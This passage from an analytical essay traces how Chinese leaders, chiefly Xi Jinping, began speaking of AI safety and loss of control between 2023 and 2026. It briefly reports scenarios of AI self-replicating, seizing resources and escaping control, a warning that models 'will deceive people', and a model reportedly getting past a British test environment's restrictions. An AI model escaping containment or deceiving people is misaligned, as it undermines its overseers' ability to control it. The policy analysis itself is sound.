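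Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of an AI safety summit in England. It contains the most explicit language that China had accepted up to then, including the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of unintended problems in keeping AI aligned with what people want. But the British hosts had led the drafting, and China had sent a vice-minister. His signature shows that Beijing found the wording acceptable, but not that Beijing would have chosen it.

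Xi addressed one narrow case of human control over AI in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to MIRI, he called reckless competition between countries over AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and said that AI could turn out to be a "Pandora's Box". Ding was worried about rivalry between states and proposed addressing it with rules made through the UN.

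### The Third Plenum

The most important domestic text of these years is the decision of the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting where the Central Committee sets policy for years ahead. In the decision, the committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The position of this clause matters more than its wording. It is in the decision's chapter on national security, the commission's subject, but in a paragraph on public safety. That paragraph starts with emergencies and natural disasters, goes on to workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards, and ends with a sentence on network security and AI. Most of these can kill a lot of people without any enemy being involved. "Security" was the better translation of *anquan* in the commission's phrase, but "safety" fits better here, and the official English text uses it.

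The committee's decision also covered generative AI in a separate passage on managing the internet. Chatbot censorship already fell under that passage, so the safety clause was probably meant to cover something else, which could as easily be accidents with self-driving cars as runaway superintelligence. But the committee did ask for a new system of oversight, while the commission had asked only for a higher level of governance.

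Two months later, in September 2024, an AI safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator was more specific. It contained the first explicit Chinese scenario of this kind, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The drafters would not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In an expanded version a year later, they added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the trigger and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. According to a commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was about threats to human survival.

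This official Chinese document contains the same fear as the extinction statement. But a regulator, not Xi, issued it as technical guidance sixteen months after the commission's meeting.

### Two study sessions

Xi's next substantial remarks on AI came at the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as risks of a kind China had not faced before. He called for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. Most of the readout covers other topics, especially China's need for its own chips and basic software.

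The closing slogan dated from 2018, but the measures were new. The commission had listed AI and early warning as separate tasks, whereas Xi now wanted early warning for AI itself. A government doesn't usually plan an emergency response to something it regards only as a propaganda problem, but a large cyberattack would call for one as much as an AI system that nobody could switch off.

At another study session, in January 2026, Xi talked about future technologies as a group. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, reports in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that he raised the danger of losing control of them but did not single out AI.

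### Xi's speech of July 2026

The World AI Conference is an annual trade fair and diplomatic gathering in Shanghai. Xi attended in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening address. The speech is better evidence than anything from 2023 because the government published the full text under his name, rather than a summary that attributed remarks to "the meeting".

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, began with questions he said humanity had to answer, including how to "get along with thinking machines". He then made four points, on innovation and growth, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance, in that order. On risk, he said AI should be a "trusted tool" and governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He repeated the list from April 2025 (laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response)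 and added that these systems should prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

In the same paragraph, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was complaining about American limits on the sale of advanced technology to China. The complaint was odd because his own doctrine makes AI one of twenty fields of national security.

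Xi mentions loss of control near the end, after a long account of what China is offering developing countries. In the official English version, he says that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and that its development must be for good. In the next sentence, he calls for precise oversight and constantly improved measures to "forestall loss of control".

The Chinese version apparently makes a tighter connection between the two. A commentary that Xinhua published two days later quotes Xi as saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). This implies that the danger grows with the technology, so AP's phrase from 2023, "the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence", would be a reasonable description of Xi's sentence.

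Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He may have mentioned it earlier, because before 2026 he made his fullest remarks on AI at study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. The Initiative he announced in 2023 already included the idea of human control. The speech was new in that Xi himself publicly used the word 失控 ("loss of control") about AI.

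Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She writes that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks on AI, or give it a "dutiful nod" in a catch-all reference with other governance topics. The April 2023 sentence and the commission's phrase both fit her description of those earlier remarks well. Lu adds that Xi had given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the speech.

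The state broadcaster CCTV headlined its item that evening with Xi's line about human control. Western reporters mostly chose a different angle. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an AP story, covered his appeal for cooperation and his criticism of American restrictions. It omitted his warning and didn't mention human control or the loss of it, although in 2023 AP had reported a warning that the commission didn't give. The German broadcaster DW also led with cooperation.

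MIRI did the opposite and put the speech at the top of its list, with the comment that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair reading, though slightly stronger than his words, which call for prevention without describing an escape. The May 2023 meeting isn't on the list. This isn't strong evidence about the meeting, because MIRI was collecting signs that China would cooperate with other countries, and a task for Chinese security officials isn't one. Still, MIRI had good reason to want an early warning from Xi's own commission, and its list goes back to 2017 and includes an ambassador's speech from July 2023.

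### What Xi may have meant

Arcesati doubts that Xi means what Western safety researchers mean. Those researchers worry mainly about alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, and about superintelligent systems that could threaten humanity if alignment fails. She finds it unclear from the speech or other policy signals whether China's leaders share this worry. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

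She sees one possible clue in the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). "Inherent" could refer to flaws in the models' design, in which case Xi may be more worried than before about AI behaving unpredictably.

Xinhua's commentary weakens this clue. It illustrates the same phrase with technological ethics, data security and regulation, then discusses biased algorithms, filter bubbles and breaches of privacy, all ordinary concerns of Chinese regulators. It also discusses the more dramatic fear, writing of stopping AI from getting out of control and turning against human well-being, but gives no sign that its writers saw this as a different kind of risk.

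An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, points to another meaning. Arcesati takes it as a sign that the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. On this view, people could lose control by handing over too many decisions, even if no machine rebelled. Some Western researchers worry about this too, but it isn't the sudden catastrophe that AP's readers would have had in mind in 2023.

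### From September to December 2026

Xi repeated the line about human control in Washington that September, on a state visit. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying in his opening remarks that the development of AI should be "always under human control". Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, found much the same wording in China's readout of the private talks, along with a call to prevent "misuse and abuse". Hours before those talks, Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him.

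According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the visit produced an agreement between the two governments to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested that in November the two sides could define which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control and decide how quickly each must tell the other when a model escapes. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month, and there seem to have been no reports by early December that it took place. The analysts ABC News interviewed thought substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon, since both countries see AI as a field of military and economic competition.

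Other statements from China's leaders were quite different. On 13 September Chen Yixin, still the minister of state security, described a danger from foreign AI that works well. He wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. AsiaOne reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In November, four months after Shanghai, Xi hosted the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Shenzhen. Xi (2026), in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, presented large AI models to business leaders as proof of the region's inventiveness. A day later Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged their wide use. To an audience that had come to talk about trade, he again presented AI mainly as good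 news, and he attached no warning to either passage.

### Why the language changed

Part of the explanation may be that Chinese scientists have persuaded officials. In 2024, Sheehan described worries about extreme risks spreading from researchers to policymakers. Several of those researchers now have official or semi-official positions. MIRI notes that the leaders of China's AI safety institute include Yi Zeng, who signed the extinction statement, and Andrew Yao, a celebrated computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The order of events is consistent with this explanation, since the scientists raised the alarm before the regulator's drafters put it in their framework, and Xi voiced it only after that.

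Lu thinks that China's own progress also mattered. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and somebody else's problem. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, and the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model during the same conference. A month later, AsiaOne reports, K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment. This happened too late to influence the speech, but such incidents would keep officials interested.

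A less flattering explanation is that Xi wanted influence abroad. He was speaking to foreign leaders at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai-based body that 29 countries had agreed to found with China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Lu also says that a country that wants to write the rules has to sound responsible, and she leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". But Xi had raised loss of control with the Politburo in January, and AI safety with Chinese scientists days before the launch. Neither audience was foreign, so diplomacy can't be the whole explanation.

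The Party may also want more control over its own companies. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese firms can publish. Arcesati says new limits on sharing Chinese models might come from fear of technology leaking abroad and have little to do with alignment. Talk of human control would give the Party a pretext for both. But Beijing has regulated algorithms firmly since 2021 without needing to warn of runaway machines.

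These motives can coexist, and some real concern seems likely because it now appears in official guidelines for Chinese developers. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. AsiaOne reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, a term that would cover an agent deleting the wrong files, and ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Arcesati is watching for an increase in technical safety research, as opposed to more regulation of the industry.
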